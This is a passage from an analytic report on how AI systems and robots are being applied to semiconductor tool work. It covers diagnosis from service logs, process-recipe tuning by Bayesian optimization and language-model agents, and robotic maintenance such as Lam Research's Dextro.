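A much simpler use of records produced one of the clearer public figures for downtime. Yeo and colleagues counted the entries in a year of repair logs and found that two kinds of failure accounted for most of the stops. The plant dropped checks that seemed to matter little and reduced the restart test from ten trials to three. Downtime then fell by more than 24 hours a week, and the plant processed about 23 more wafers a week. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the dropped checks may have guarded against faults too rare to show up in a single year.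 Still, it suggests that some plants could learn something useful by counting log entries they have never counted.

### Language models that read manuals and service notes

Sensor readings need interpretation, so researchers have begun to give language models the written records too. ASML is doing this with Mistral AI, in which it has invested. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists searching logs for root causes among the first uses. According to Digital Today, Mistral's Forge platform trains models on a company's documents and operating records without the data leaving that company's computer systems.

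*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an assistant built at the German chipmaker Infineon for engineers who investigate failed chips. It plans a search, queries the company's past cases and internal wiki, and uses the results to decide what to look up next. *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea on army trucks.

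| Work | Test material | Compared with | Result | Did experts judge the answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | 117 lots from one fab | Ordinary limits | 81% of faults found, against 52% | Indirectly, through their past investigations |
| Dobrovsky and colleagues | 15 questions about chip failures | Other versions of the same assistant | Best version averaged 3.6 out of 5 | No, a language model compared them with reference answers |
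| *SemiFA* | Five cases with invented tool data | The same system without tool data or past cases | 3.73 out of 5 with tool data, 2.74 without | No, GPT-4o did |
| Lukens and colleagues | Invented complaints based on a 1998 truck manual | Ordinary text search | Search was better at picking the fault code | No, each complaint had a known code |
| ASML and Mistral AI | Error logs and service records | ASML's engineers | Some faults identified over 70% faster, with equal accuracy | ASML compared accuracy with its engineers' |

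The result in the last row, which ASML (2026) reported in June, is the most relevant because it concerns ASML's own machines. But the claim covers only "certain sub-system errors", which may be the easy ones, and ASML does not report the number of cases.

The Infineon assistant ran on models that are now old, so a current model would probably score higher. The scores are also doubtful because Mixtral both graded the answers and powered the best version of the assistant. More important for toolmakers, Dobrovsky and colleagues found in early experiments that answer quality depended more on the question, including whether the records contained the answer, than on the assistant's design. A stronger model would make better use of the records, but it couldn't retrieve information that nobody had recorded.

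Few of these tests used expert judges, probably because experts are expensive. Lukens and colleagues found in an earlier study that checking answers with specialists took too much time and money. Their result on the truck manual, which lists 224 malfunctions, suggests that a toolmaker may not need a language model to match a symptom with a listed alarm.

*SemiFA*'s scores are based on tool data that its developer wrote by hand, and real logs would probably contain less obvious clues. The developer tried to train a model on 790 examples, but it largely memorised them, and he or she now thinks at least 5,000 real reports are needed. A large toolmaker may well have that many service reports, but they may not contain as much of the engineers' reasoning as Bosch's maintenance records do.

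### What the records leave out

Suppose a chamber won't hold its vacuum. A technician suspects a leaking seal, sprays helium around it and finds no leak. She hears a valve close more slowly than usual, replaces it, and the pressure recovers. Her note reads "valve replaced, fixed". A program that learns from the note will connect poor vacuum with the valve. It won't learn how she ruled out the seal or that the valve sounded wrong, so it may recommend a new valve the next time a seal leaks.

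Hu and colleagues warn that technicians' notes are often incomplete or inconsistent, and that careful prompting can't fully make up for what is missing. Wind power has the same problem. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) used language models to audit repair logs for poor data, and *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) uses them to correct and enrich the entries. A model can often work out from the rest of a note that someone has chosen the wrong fault category, but it can't recover a step that the technician never wrote down, such as the helium test.

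More sensors, cameras or questions could fill some of these gaps.

| Missing from the record | What could supply it | What might still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sound of a valve or pump | A microphone or vibration sensor | Enough recordings of parts that later failed |
| A burnt or chemical smell | A gas sensor | Gases that nobody thought to look for |
| The force and feel of a fitting | A torque-measuring screwdriver or a glove with sensors | The skill to react to what the hand feels |
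| Readings shown only on a panel | A camera, or the toolmaker's agreement to share them | Very little |
| Causes that the technician ruled out | A recording of the repair, or an AI system that asks about it | Hunches that the technician can't explain |
| What "fixed" meant | Part numbers, settings before and after, and video | Whether the repair or chance ended the fault |
| Why the machine was good enough to hand back | A recording of the discussion with the fab | The shared standard behind the decision |

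Microphones are probably the easiest sensors to add, and Hu and colleagues already include sound and vibration among the data modern fabs can collect. Sensors help less with the feel of a fitting, because a robot or an untrained person would still have to practise.

The ruled-out causes may be the most valuable item in the table, and recording them doesn't require new hardware. An AI system could prompt the technician with "What else did you check?" before letting her close the report. This is relational knowledge, and the answer would take her a minute, but she might well type "nothing" at the end of a night shift when the fab needs its machine back.

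Video would capture more with less effort from the technician, but a chipmaker may not want a toolmaker's cameras in its fab. A toolmaker could start in its own assembly halls and training centres, where no customer's secrets are on view. Recordings of training classes would show beginners making mistakes and trainers explaining what went wrong, which service reports seldom record. They wouldn't show the oddities of a particular fab, or faults that nobody at the training centre had seen.

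## How well AI develops and tunes process recipes

Recipe development allows a direct comparison between AI and engineers' intuition because the results are measurable. Engineers search for settings that produce the right shape on the wafer, and choose what to try next largely from experience. If a program reaches the same target for less money, it matters little that the engineers couldn't have explained their choices.

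The main difficulty for a program is that data is expensive. One trial costs over $1,000 for the wafer and the use of the machine and electron microscope, according to Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Engineers therefore usually test only about a hundred recipes for a process. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a talk about the same study, puts the number of possible recipes at more than 100 trillion.

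### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

Kanarik and colleagues, who worked at Lam Research, turned recipe development into a game. They ran it on a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair contest. Each player had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by choosing 11 settings. For every recipe, the simulator returned six measurements, such as the hole's width and the amount of protective mask left, along with a cross-sectional picture of the hole. A player won when all six measurements were within their limits. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of winning.

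Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A batch of four therefore cost $5,000.

Six engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, for reasons they could explain with physics. They all improved quickly at first, then slowed down because they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. This figure is rough because each group had only three people, but attempts to put a price on experience are rare. The cheapest win, by a senior engineer, cost $105,000, which pays for about 84 recipes at four per batch. Slides by Lam Research give half a day per recipe on a real machine, so 84 recipes would take six weeks.

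The computer players were three versions of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. For any untried recipe, the model predicts how far the result will be from the target and how uncertain that prediction is. The most successful version then tried the recipe with the lowest score:

score = predicted distance from target − k × uncertainty

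The number k sets how much weight the algorithm gives to uncertainty. Suppose k is 1, and one recipe has a predicted distance of 10 with an uncertainty of 2, while another has a predicted distance of 14 with an uncertainty of 8. Their scores are 10 − 2 = 8 and 14 − 8 = 6, so the algorithm tries the second recipe, despite its worse prediction, because it might turn out much better.

The algorithms had no information about etching. They began each game with 32 random recipes and then chose one recipe at a time. Each algorithm played 100 games, and together they beat the best engineer's cost in 13 of the 300. Kanarik and colleagues let one losing game continue, and it reached the target at $739,000. The rules slightly disadvantaged the algorithms, which couldn't use the pictures and paid $2,000 per recipe because they never ordered more than one at a time. But that can't explain a cost seven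 times as high as the engineer's. In *Silicon Semiconductor*'s *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik said the algorithms "just got lost" at the beginning.

### Why the best handover comes in the middle

The researchers then let the best engineer start the game and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received all the engineer's results up to that point and a narrower range for the settings. The researchers tried five handover points and ran 100 games per algorithm at each.

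After the earliest handover, the algorithms cost less than the engineer working alone in only 20% to 43% of games. All three algorithms did best with the middle handover point, where the most successful one had a median total cost of $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. Later handovers cost more again.

The total cost of developing a recipe is the cost of the engineer's trials plus the cost of the algorithm's. The engineer's early recipes are worth paying for because they narrow the algorithm's search and save many trials. Later, the engineer makes small adjustments that often fail, and each one adds cost while providing little information the algorithm can use. The total is lowest if the engineer hands over when one more batch would cost as much as it saves.

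The narrower ranges also helped, raising a random recipe's chance of winning to 0.27%, 90 times the original chance. Engineers may need years of experience to choose such ranges well, but they can write them down in a minute, so at least part of the engineer's contribution was knowledge that people can state.

Kanarik and colleagues could not say how to find the best handover point in advance. They expected it to come later when there are more settings to explore, and very early when engineers only need to match one chamber to a working one. They also expected engineers to find it hard not to intervene, because the algorithm changes many settings at once without explanation and runs trials that look wasteful.

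The result is now a historical benchmark, because those algorithms started with no prior knowledge. Language models are trained on text about how pressure or gas flow affects a plasma, so they need not begin with 32 random recipes. Kanarik and colleagues wrote that good prior knowledge might compete with having a human start the search, although they thought any player would still need new data close to the target.

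Simulators are another source of prior knowledge. According to the Lam slides, simulating one recipe takes eight minutes and costs 11 cents. The company used 240,533 of these simulations to train a neural network that approximates the simulator's output in about a thousandth of a second. The same number of real trials, at half a day each, would have taken one machine more than 300 years. According to the slides, simulators are worth learning from even when their predictions are imprecise.

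No one seems to have published results for a current language model playing Lam's game, which would be the most direct comparison with the engineers.

### A better result on a production machine

Bayesian optimization has since done well against an engineer on real wafers. A laser can cut a finished wafer into separate chips, and engineers typically need two to four weeks to find the settings for a new product. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimization to choose 11 settings for a laser that passes over each cutting line three times. The search took about three weeks and used four production wafers.

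| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Cutting lines with chipping | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing recipe for other products | 3.70 | 50% | No |
| Existing recipe, adapted by an engineer | 3.01 | 1% | Yes |
| Algorithm's recipe | 3.25 | 10% | Yes |
| Algorithm's recipe, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | 5% | Yes |

The algorithm's recipe was 8% faster than the engineer's and produced chips that were about as strong, but it caused more chipping. It also used laser settings that contradicted what engineers commonly believe.

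The algorithm probably did better here than in Lam's game because trials were cheaper. Dozens fit on one wafer, and strength tests, which break the chips, came only after a long search using a microscope. Experts still had to decide how to weigh speed against strength, and to design the three passes. Technicians could run the rest, which would free an engineer for several weeks even if the recipe were no better.

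The fastest recipe came from an engineer who improved on the algorithm's work, the reverse of the order Lam used. Because that recipe drew on both the algorithm's three weeks and the engineer's time, it doesn't show which of them was better at fine-tuning. Leeftink and colleagues also ran only one search on production wafers and checked each final recipe on a single wafer.

### What language models add

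In atomic layer deposition, a film stops growing in each cycle once the gases have reacted with the whole surface. Engineers look for the shortest doses of gas that still achieve this. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, this task in a simulated reactor. The models usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as specialists report in published work. An earlier machine-learning method needed almost ten times as many as the models' better runs, although it had more settings to tune.

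o3 needed 21 experiments on average when it had no suggestion of where to start, and 13 when it was given a one-sentence hint that one of the gases probably had a low vapour pressure. An engineer could give that hint in a few seconds, but someone would have to think to ask for it.

But the models themselves judged when a recipe was good enough, and they sometimes stopped too early. In one difficult case, GPT-5's recipes produced on average only 86% as much film as longer doses would have. Yanguas-Gil also tested o3 on a process in which the film never stopped growing, which meant the chemistry was unsuitable. The model identified the problem in only three to six runs out of ten, depending on how strong the effect was. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but in the runs where it missed the problem, it tended not to try very long doses. Both models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may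 check more carefully.

Language models are often better at suggesting a direction than an exact number. *LLM-Augmented Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Policies for Chiplet Design Space Exploration* (2026), which is about chip design, therefore uses a language model to suggest where to search and Bayesian optimization to choose the numbers. This resembles Lam's handover, except that the language model takes the engineer's place.

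Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, used a language model to make a simulator match a real etch process. The process cuts deep trenches in silicon by alternating between etching the silicon and coating the trench walls to protect them. The simulator needs eight numbers describing the particles that reach the wafer. The machine's settings don't give these numbers, so the researchers had to infer them from 12 real trenches they had measured in cross-section.

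The table compares four ways of choosing which numbers to try. An error of 1 is equivalent to trenches with a depth that is off by 10% and walls that are off by two degrees.

| Source of suggestions | Error after ten rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Random changes | 1.858 |
| Random changes and a statistical model | 0.974 |
| Random changes and a language model | 0.772 |
| All three | 0.400 |

The language model helped early on, when the statistical model had too few results to learn from. But the researchers had put rules of thumb in its instructions, such as increasing the etching if the simulated trench was too shallow, so the test can't show how much the model's own knowledge helped. Accuracy was similar with four different language models, so the instructions may have mattered more than the choice of model.

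The researchers then predicted the shapes of eight more trenches made with the same recipe. The depths were wrong by 2.5% on average and the wall angles by 0.85 degrees. The task was easy enough that simpler methods give slightly smaller errors. If we join the depths of the 12 measured trenches with straight lines, separately for each number of etching cycles, the average depth error is about 1.7%. Using the average wall angle of those 12 trenches as every prediction gives an error of 0.75 degrees. A simulator would be much more useful if it could predict the results of a new recipe, but Jia and colleagues calibrated theirs separately for each recipe.

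### Correcting the pattern on a reticle

Light blurs and distorts fine patterns, so a fab alters the pattern on the reticle to compensate. The recipe for these corrections can run to thousands of lines. Engineers add a local rule whenever they find a place that prints badly, and the new rule may cause problems elsewhere. The reasons for each rule tend to be scattered among engineers, code and logs.

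*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for examining a layout and access to commercial simulation software. After each trial, the model recorded what had worked and under which conditions, and it consulted these notes before the next trial. The test used 20 small layouts from a public design library for 45-nanometre chips, with ten trials each. The table gives the average worst error across the layouts, where the worst error is the greatest distance between a printed edge and its intended position.

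| Method | Transistor gates | First layer of wiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Best of six other language-model agents | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without notes or earlier trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The comparison with Bayesian optimization is uneven because that method could adjust only general settings, while the language models could also write local rules. But it illustrates an advantage of language models, which can propose a kind of change nobody listed beforehand.

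The notes helped, but the version with no notes and no memory of earlier trials still achieved about four-fifths of the full improvement on the gates and over nine-tenths on the wiring. That improvement must have come from the model's own knowledge and from the manuals, guidance and tools that people had prepared. This fits the view that AI can quickly learn a lot from what people have written down.

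The starting recipe may also have been easy to improve, since the median worst error on the gates fell to 8.4 nanometres after a single trial. No engineer took part in Li and colleagues' study, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better with ten trials.

### Coating X-ray mirrors from an incomplete archive

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test of a language model, in which an AI agent wrote recipes for a real coating machine. Each mirror needed 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. A shutter controls how long each material lands on the glass, so writing a recipe requires knowing how fast the material arrives.

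The laboratory's archive of earlier coatings had errors and gaps. One analysis was attached to the wrong sample, some recorded thicknesses predated repeat analyses that gave different results, and the sample labelled as the best had no recipe or log. A separate AI session read the archive, worked out the two rates and passed them to the agent, which had no access to the archive.

The agent divided each layer's thickness by its deposition rate to get the shutter times, about 31 seconds for ruthenium and 133 for carbon. Both mirrors it made this way came out about 20% too thick. They agreed to within 1%, so the error was systematic. Carbon was depositing about 30% faster than the archive indicated, although almost the same times had given the right thickness a few months earlier. An engineer relying on the archive would presumably have made the same mistake.

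The agent then used a slightly better model, in which the first few seconds of each exposure add nothing:

thickness = rate × (time − 6.07 seconds)

The agent calculated new rates from the two failed mirrors and cut the carbon time to 104 seconds. The next mirror was 2.26% off, and after another correction, the following one was 0.79% off. Both were within the 3% limit the researchers had set in advance. Three earlier coatings with identical times had differed by 1.7%, so a result much closer than 0.79% would have been partly luck. The agent's sessions cost about $42.

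People helped the agent a good deal by loading the glass, measuring the mirrors and analysing the X-ray data. They also changed its instructions seven times, and three of those changes added knowledge that the calibration record lacked, such as how the vacuum and gas system worked. Before the real runs, a researcher found that the machine's configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. Later the operator forgot to load any glass, and the agent ran a whole recipe on an empty holder because no sensor could detect that the glass was missing. An AI system that relies only on files and sensor data will be vulnerable to mistakes like these.

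The agent's judgement was also uneven. The ruthenium base layer beneath the mirror came out a third too thin, and the agent kept the same coating time for later mirrors despite evidence of the error. Penkov and colleagues planned to coat a mirror using a new recipe that a person had written in the same software, but never did, so nobody knows whether an engineer would have needed fewer corrections. Penkov owns the company that sells the software, although the paper reports many of the software's faults.

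### How close the tests come to production

| Study | Setting | What had to be right | Help from people | Human opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kanarik and colleagues | Simulated etching | Six measurements of a hole | None, or an engineer's early results and ranges | Six engineers |
| Leeftink and colleagues | Real machine, production wafers | Speed, strength, width and damage | Priorities and design of the passes | One engineer |
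| Yanguas-Gil | Simulated deposition | Two dose times | A short explanation, sometimes a hint | Published work only |
| Jia and colleagues | Simulator fitted to real trenches | Depth and wall angle | Rules of thumb | None |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated printing | Worst edge error, within other limits | Manuals, guidance and tools | None |
| Penkov and colleagues | Real laboratory machine | Average thickness of a pair of layers | Rates from the archive, instructions and measurements | None |

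Only the dicing study compared an algorithm with an engineer on a production process, and that algorithm was not a language model. The language-model studies had easier targets or no human comparison. They are good evidence that language models can make useful early choices, where Lam's algorithms failed, but they don't show that a language model can replace Lam's senior engineer.

Meeting one target is also much easier than meeting several at once. Penkov's agent could correct a layer that was too thick by shortening the process time, but in Lam's game, a change that corrected the hole's width might use up too much of the mask. A production recipe must also keep working as the chamber ages and on every machine that runs it, and none of these studies tested that for long.

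### What the mirror result means for EUV optics

The coating on an EUV mirror also consists of many thin pairs of layers. When light strikes such a mirror almost head-on, it reflects a wavelength of roughly twice the thickness of a pair. The pairs in Penkov's mirrors were therefore about the right thickness for 13.5-nanometre EUV light, although EUV mirrors normally use molybdenum and silicon.

The results were rough by the standard of a scanner. An error in the thickness of the pairs shifts the reflected wavelength by about the same percentage, and the light in a scanner has to fall within about 1% of 13.5 nanometres. A mirror with a 2.26% error would reflect best outside that band, and one with a 0.79% error would be only just inside it. A scanner also has many mirrors in a row, so their coatings have to match. Penkov and colleagues scored their mirrors on thickness rather than on how much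 light they reflected at their intended wavelength.

The result suggests that an agent could take over part of the work of developing a coating recipe, which can take optiX fab up to two years. The agent decided on a correction very quickly, so the time saved would depend on how much of the development time engineers spend deciding what to change rather than coating and measuring.

It also suggests that keeping old coating rates secret gives little protection against rivals. The archive's rate for carbon was badly wrong, and measurements of two failed mirrors were enough to replace it. A rival with a good coating machine and X-ray equipment could do the same without any records from Zeiss. But the agent started with flat glass that someone else had made, and it did no polishing. It also did not have to coat a large curved surface evenly or measure that surface's shape, which Zeiss considers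 the harder problem.

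## What robots can do in assembling, aligning and servicing tools

The AI agent that coated X-ray mirrors could work out its own shutter times, but a person had to load the glass into the machine and on one occasion forgot to. Building and servicing chip tools involves a lot of this kind of manual work. Robots already carry wafers around most fabs, but the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported in November 2026 that people still maintain the machines and supply the parts. How soon robots could take over depends on the task, since a robot may tighten bolts better than a technician but be unable to plug in a cable.

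### The physical jobs

Tolerances differ widely within each kind of job, so the ones below are only examples.

| Job | Tolerance | What a person goes by | How often it recurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting and fastening parts | A gap of 0.02 mm in the tightest robot tests; a set torque for a bolt | Sight to get close, then touch | Many times in building one machine; about monthly for some etch chamber parts |
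| Routing cables and hoses | Millimetres along the route, less at the connector | Sight, and the pull of the cable | Mostly once, when the machine is built |
| Cleaning chambers | No residue that could flake off onto a wafer | Sight | Perhaps monthly |
| Handling optics | A few nanometres of contamination can ruin an EUV collector mirror | Sight, and care not to touch the surface | At assembly, and when an optic wears out |
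| Aligning modules | Micrometres or less | An instrument's reading, and the feel of the screw | At assembly and after some repairs |

A cable can be harder for a robot to handle than a mirror, even though the cable needs positioning only to within millimetres. The cable changes shape when pulled, and the gripper may hide part of it, whereas the mirror is rigid. People also shed skin and fibres, so a clean robot has an advantage with optics. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* likewise argues that, for the most sensitive processes, people should not be near exposed wafers at all.

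### Repeating a movement and coping with a change

A robot's repeatability is how closely it returns to the same position each time. Universal Robots rates its UR5e arm at about 0.03 millimetres, which is better than most people could do by hand. But if a bracket has shifted a millimetre since yesterday, a robot that only repeats its movements will miss it by a millimetre every time.

Unlike robots, technicians adjust to the bracket without thinking about it, but they are less consistent. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* notes that people make small changes to a procedure from person to person and shift to shift. Fabs dislike this variation for the same reasons that led Intel to copy even the bends in its pipes.

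A more precise arm would not by itself solve the bracket problem, as an experiment by Ma, Meng and colleagues illustrates (*InsertAnything*, 2026). They trained a program in simulation to push pegs into holes, then ran it on a real arm with force sensors in its fingertips. In training, the program earned little reward for pushing down before it had lined up the peg, so it learned not to push too early. On the real arm, it used the measured forces to correct its movement 15 times a second.

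The researchers also trained versions that used only positions. Each version had 20 attempts at each shape, with a gap of 0.02 millimetres.

| Shape of peg | Successes with force sensing | Successes without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round | 20 | 15 |
| Hexagonal | 20 | 10 |
| Triangular | 17 | 14 |
| L-shaped | 18 | 6 |

The robot then received a false position for the hexagonal hole, two to three millimetres from the true one, an error at least 100 times the gap. The version with force sensing still succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts, compared with 7 of 15 without it. Even an arm with sub-micron precision would have gone to the wrong place if it had no sense of touch.

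This is good evidence that robots can learn some of what Collins calls somatic knowledge. The program learned in simulation which movements relieved the force, so nobody had to describe how a slightly tilted peg feels. The result also suggests a weakness in learning from video, since the desk cameras in Shenzhen record where a trainee's hands go but not how hard they press.

But the test left out much of a technician's job. The peg was already in the gripper, which always pointed straight down, and someone had guided the arm by hand to show it where the hole was.

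### Lam's Dextro

Lam Research's Dextro, a cobot (a robot built to work beside people), already services etch tools in production fabs. *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) describes it as a UR5e arm on a mobile cart. Staff dock the cart at a machine that is out of production, and a fab engineer or technician then operates the robot remotely. Docking presumably removes much of the variation that robots handle poorly, since the arm starts from a known position in front of a standard chamber.

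At its launch in December 2024, Dextro worked on Lam's Flex G and H etch tools and did three jobs:

- It installs and compresses parts that wear out, with what Lam calls "more than two times the accuracy of manual application". Their fit affects etching at the wafer's edge.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum. Lam says people get this wrong up to 5% of the time.
- It removes polymer from the chamber walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. People who do this by hand need heavy breathing equipment.

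All the performance figures for Dextro come from Lam. In the launch announcement, carried by Semiconductor Digest, Lam does not explain what it measured to support its claim of twice the accuracy, how many parts it tested or how experienced the people in the comparison were. Lam also mentions sub-micron precision, which is more than 30 times finer than the arm's rated repeatability. Any such precision would have to come from the attachments on the end of the arm or from the way a part settles against the chamber.

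Dextro takes up to 30 minutes to do a job, including docking, and the same job takes two to four times as long by hand. One robot can look after up to 100 chambers that each need the job once a month. That is up to 50 hours of work a month, compared with 100 to 200 hours by hand. A fab would therefore save 50 to 150 hours a month on that job, but someone still has to operate the robot.

Lam has extended Dextro quickly since then. In the first quarter of 2026 Dextro went from covering six types of tool to eight, according to JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and Lam was about to ship the first unit for a deposition tool. In July Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said that the number of maintenance tasks the company could automate had doubled since the start of the year, and that it was still "in the very early stages of a multiyear rollout", according to a transcript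 from StatementDog, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Lam had first tried many of these methods in flash memory plants and was extending them to DRAM, the working memory of computers.

By October, Dextro had helped Lam win pay-for-performance service contracts with several memory makers (*Lam Research Corporation* (2026), a transcript of that month's earnings call). These contracts are better evidence than the accuracy claim, because Lam presumably loses money under them if its machines stop too often. But they also cover Lam's monitoring software, so Dextro's contribution is unclear. Lam does not seem to have published how many Dextro units are in use or how often they fail.

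Dextro has not yet shrunk Lam's workforce, which grew by about 1,900 people, mainly in factories and field teams, to about 24,300 in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 54% higher than a year earlier, so Lam might have hired more people without the robots.

Lam has built some of a technician's skill at these few jobs into equipment, as ASML did with the machines that make its nozzles, and neither company needed an AI system that had learned the whole trade.

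### What learned skills could do by late 2026

Dextro does jobs that Lam chose and prepared in advance. Much of assembly is less predictable. Researchers are trying to automate it with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Such models did badly at plugging in connectors in *WireCraft* (2026), a set of simulated wiring tasks. They often brought an Ethernet-style connector to within two centimetres of the socket but failed to insert it, despite a generous clearance of three millimetres. *CableVLA* (Teng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known model, π0.5, never succeeded and another succeeded in about 3% of attempts. A program that received exact positions from the simulator solved the task reliably, so the movement was possible. The models probably struggled mainly to work out where the connector was.

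*FlexWAM* (2026) varies how much a robot relies on each camera. The robot mainly uses a side view while carrying a part and a wrist camera while aligning it. It inserted L-shaped pegs in 95% of attempts and round pegs in 80% or 100%, depending on the underlying model. With an Ethernet cable, it misaligned the connector in 10% to 20% of attempts, compared with 30% to 45% for other methods. But it ended up far from the socket in another 15% to 20%, so even the better version succeeded in at most about three-quarters of attempts.

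Teng and colleagues added touch sensors and a program that tracks the cable's shape and which side of each post it passes. In 345 simulated trials, the success rate for routing the cable rose from 62.6% to 84.9%.

Robots can learn a narrow skill quickly when they can practise on the real object. In *SymmGrid* (2026), an arm learned to seat a rope in a bracket with 98% success after as little as 10.9 minutes. A small weight kept the rope taut, so its shape was easier to predict than a loose hose's. Learning speed is not always the obstacle, though, since a new technician might need about as long to get a fiddly clip right every time.

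Long jobs are much harder because errors accumulate. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot that cleaned a table in three steps scored 86.6%, with a third of a point for each step. Over ten runs, that is about 26 of 30 steps, so the robot finished the whole job in only six to eight runs. In *JARVIS* (2026), AI agents that followed a picture manual to build with bricks scored far worse when they had to add three to five bricks instead of one or two.

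Chip tools take far more than five steps to build. If a robot succeeds at each insertion 95% of the time, it will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it detects each failure and tries again with the same chance of success, it will complete all 20 about 95% of the time. Detecting failures can therefore help more than making the first attempt somewhat better. But the second try may be less likely to succeed than the first, since a part that jams once will often jam again, and trying again can't repair a scratched mirror.

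### Alignment by a measured signal

Much of optical alignment suits machines better than plugging in a cable does, even though alignment looks like the most delicate job. The person or program adjusting the optics gets a numerical measure of the alignment and doesn't have to judge it by touch.

Take the alignment of two optical fibres, which makers of fibre-optic parts have automated for many years. A laser shines through one fibre, and a detector measures how much light comes out of the other. For fibres that carry identical, roughly bell-shaped beams, the light falls off with sideways distance as follows:

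light received = maximum × e^(−d²/w²)

Here d is the distance from perfect alignment, and w is the radius of the beam, about 5 micrometres in ordinary telecoms fibre. An error of 1 micrometre loses 4% of the light, and an error of 5 micrometres loses 63%.

A program given the curve's shape can find its peak from three readings. If it moves the fibre to −3, 0 and +3 micrometres and measures light in the proportions 37, 85 and 96, only a peak at +2 micrometres fits all three readings, so it can move the fibre straight there. But at 20 micrometres from the peak, the light falls to about a ten-millionth of the maximum, too little for many detectors to distinguish from noise, so a person or a camera-guided system has to bring the fibres roughly into line first.

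A module with several mirrors is more complicated because each screw affects more than one measurement. A program can turn each screw slightly and record the effects. For example, one turn of screw A might move a spot of light 3 units right and 1 up, while one turn of screw B moves it 1 right and 2 up. To move the spot 5 right and 5 up, the program solves two equations and finds that it should turn A once and B twice. A technician may learn the same relationship through practice but be unable to explain it.

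For the creeping mount described earlier, the program could wait and measure again overnight. If locking a screw always shifts the mirror by the same small amount, the program could offset its target to compensate. Adjustments that have motors would not require a feel for the screw.

This makes unwritten skill in alignment a weaker barrier than it first appears. Automating alignment still requires an instrument that measures the right thing, enough room to fit motors, and a decision about what counts as good enough. A good search program wouldn't make up for a lack of measuring instruments like Zeiss's.

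### Changing the machine to suit the robot

Toolmakers could avoid some of the difficult handwork by redesigning their machines. Guide pins would bring a part into position even if the robot placed it slightly off. Bolts that stay attached to their part can't fall into a chamber. A module that slides out whole could go to a workshop for repair while a new one takes its place. Dextro, which docks at the tool, depends on a modest version of this idea.

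Fabs have adapted to robots before. Robots could take over carrying wafers partly because the industry agreed on standard containers and loading ports. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are now working on common charging standards for mobile robots in fabs, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*. Standardizing chargers is a much smaller step than standardizing bolts and hoses, but rival chipmakers seem to accept that they will have to adapt their fabs for robots.

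Redesigns would take a long time to reach most machines, because Lam alone has more than 100,000 chambers installed and fabs keep old machines in use for decades. In a scanner, a robot's arm or a sliding module would also compete for space with lenses, stages and cooling pipes. Customers who copy everything exactly may resist even small improvements to parts such as bolts. Redesigning a machine to guide a robot through assembly would also make it easier for a rival's technicians to assemble, which could give away some of the toolmaker's unwritten knowledge.

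The opposite approach is to leave the machine unchanged and build a humanoid robot that can work where people do. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker owned by Hyundai, will start testing its humanoid Atlas at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in early 2027, in Atlas's first trial outside the car industry (The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026)). Samsung has set up its own robotics team and expects to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028, according to ETNews. Its first target is likely to be preventive maintenance (Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). The dates suggest that even a chipmaker keen on robots doesn't think the technology is ready for general maintenance today.

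In the meantime, people could do the handwork under an AI system's direction. They would be most useful for loose cables, awkward access and parts that don't fit as drawn, where robots do worst. But directions through a headset can't make a person's grip more consistent, so they would help less with the jobs that Dextro does. A technician who uses a robot for the bolts and routes the hoses by hand may do better than either would alone.

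### Few machines, few repetitions

Toolmakers build few machines compared with other manufacturers. ASML deploys about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, while a car plant may build that many cars in a few hours. This weakens the case for robots, because the cost of designing grippers and fixtures and programming the robot is spread over fewer machines.

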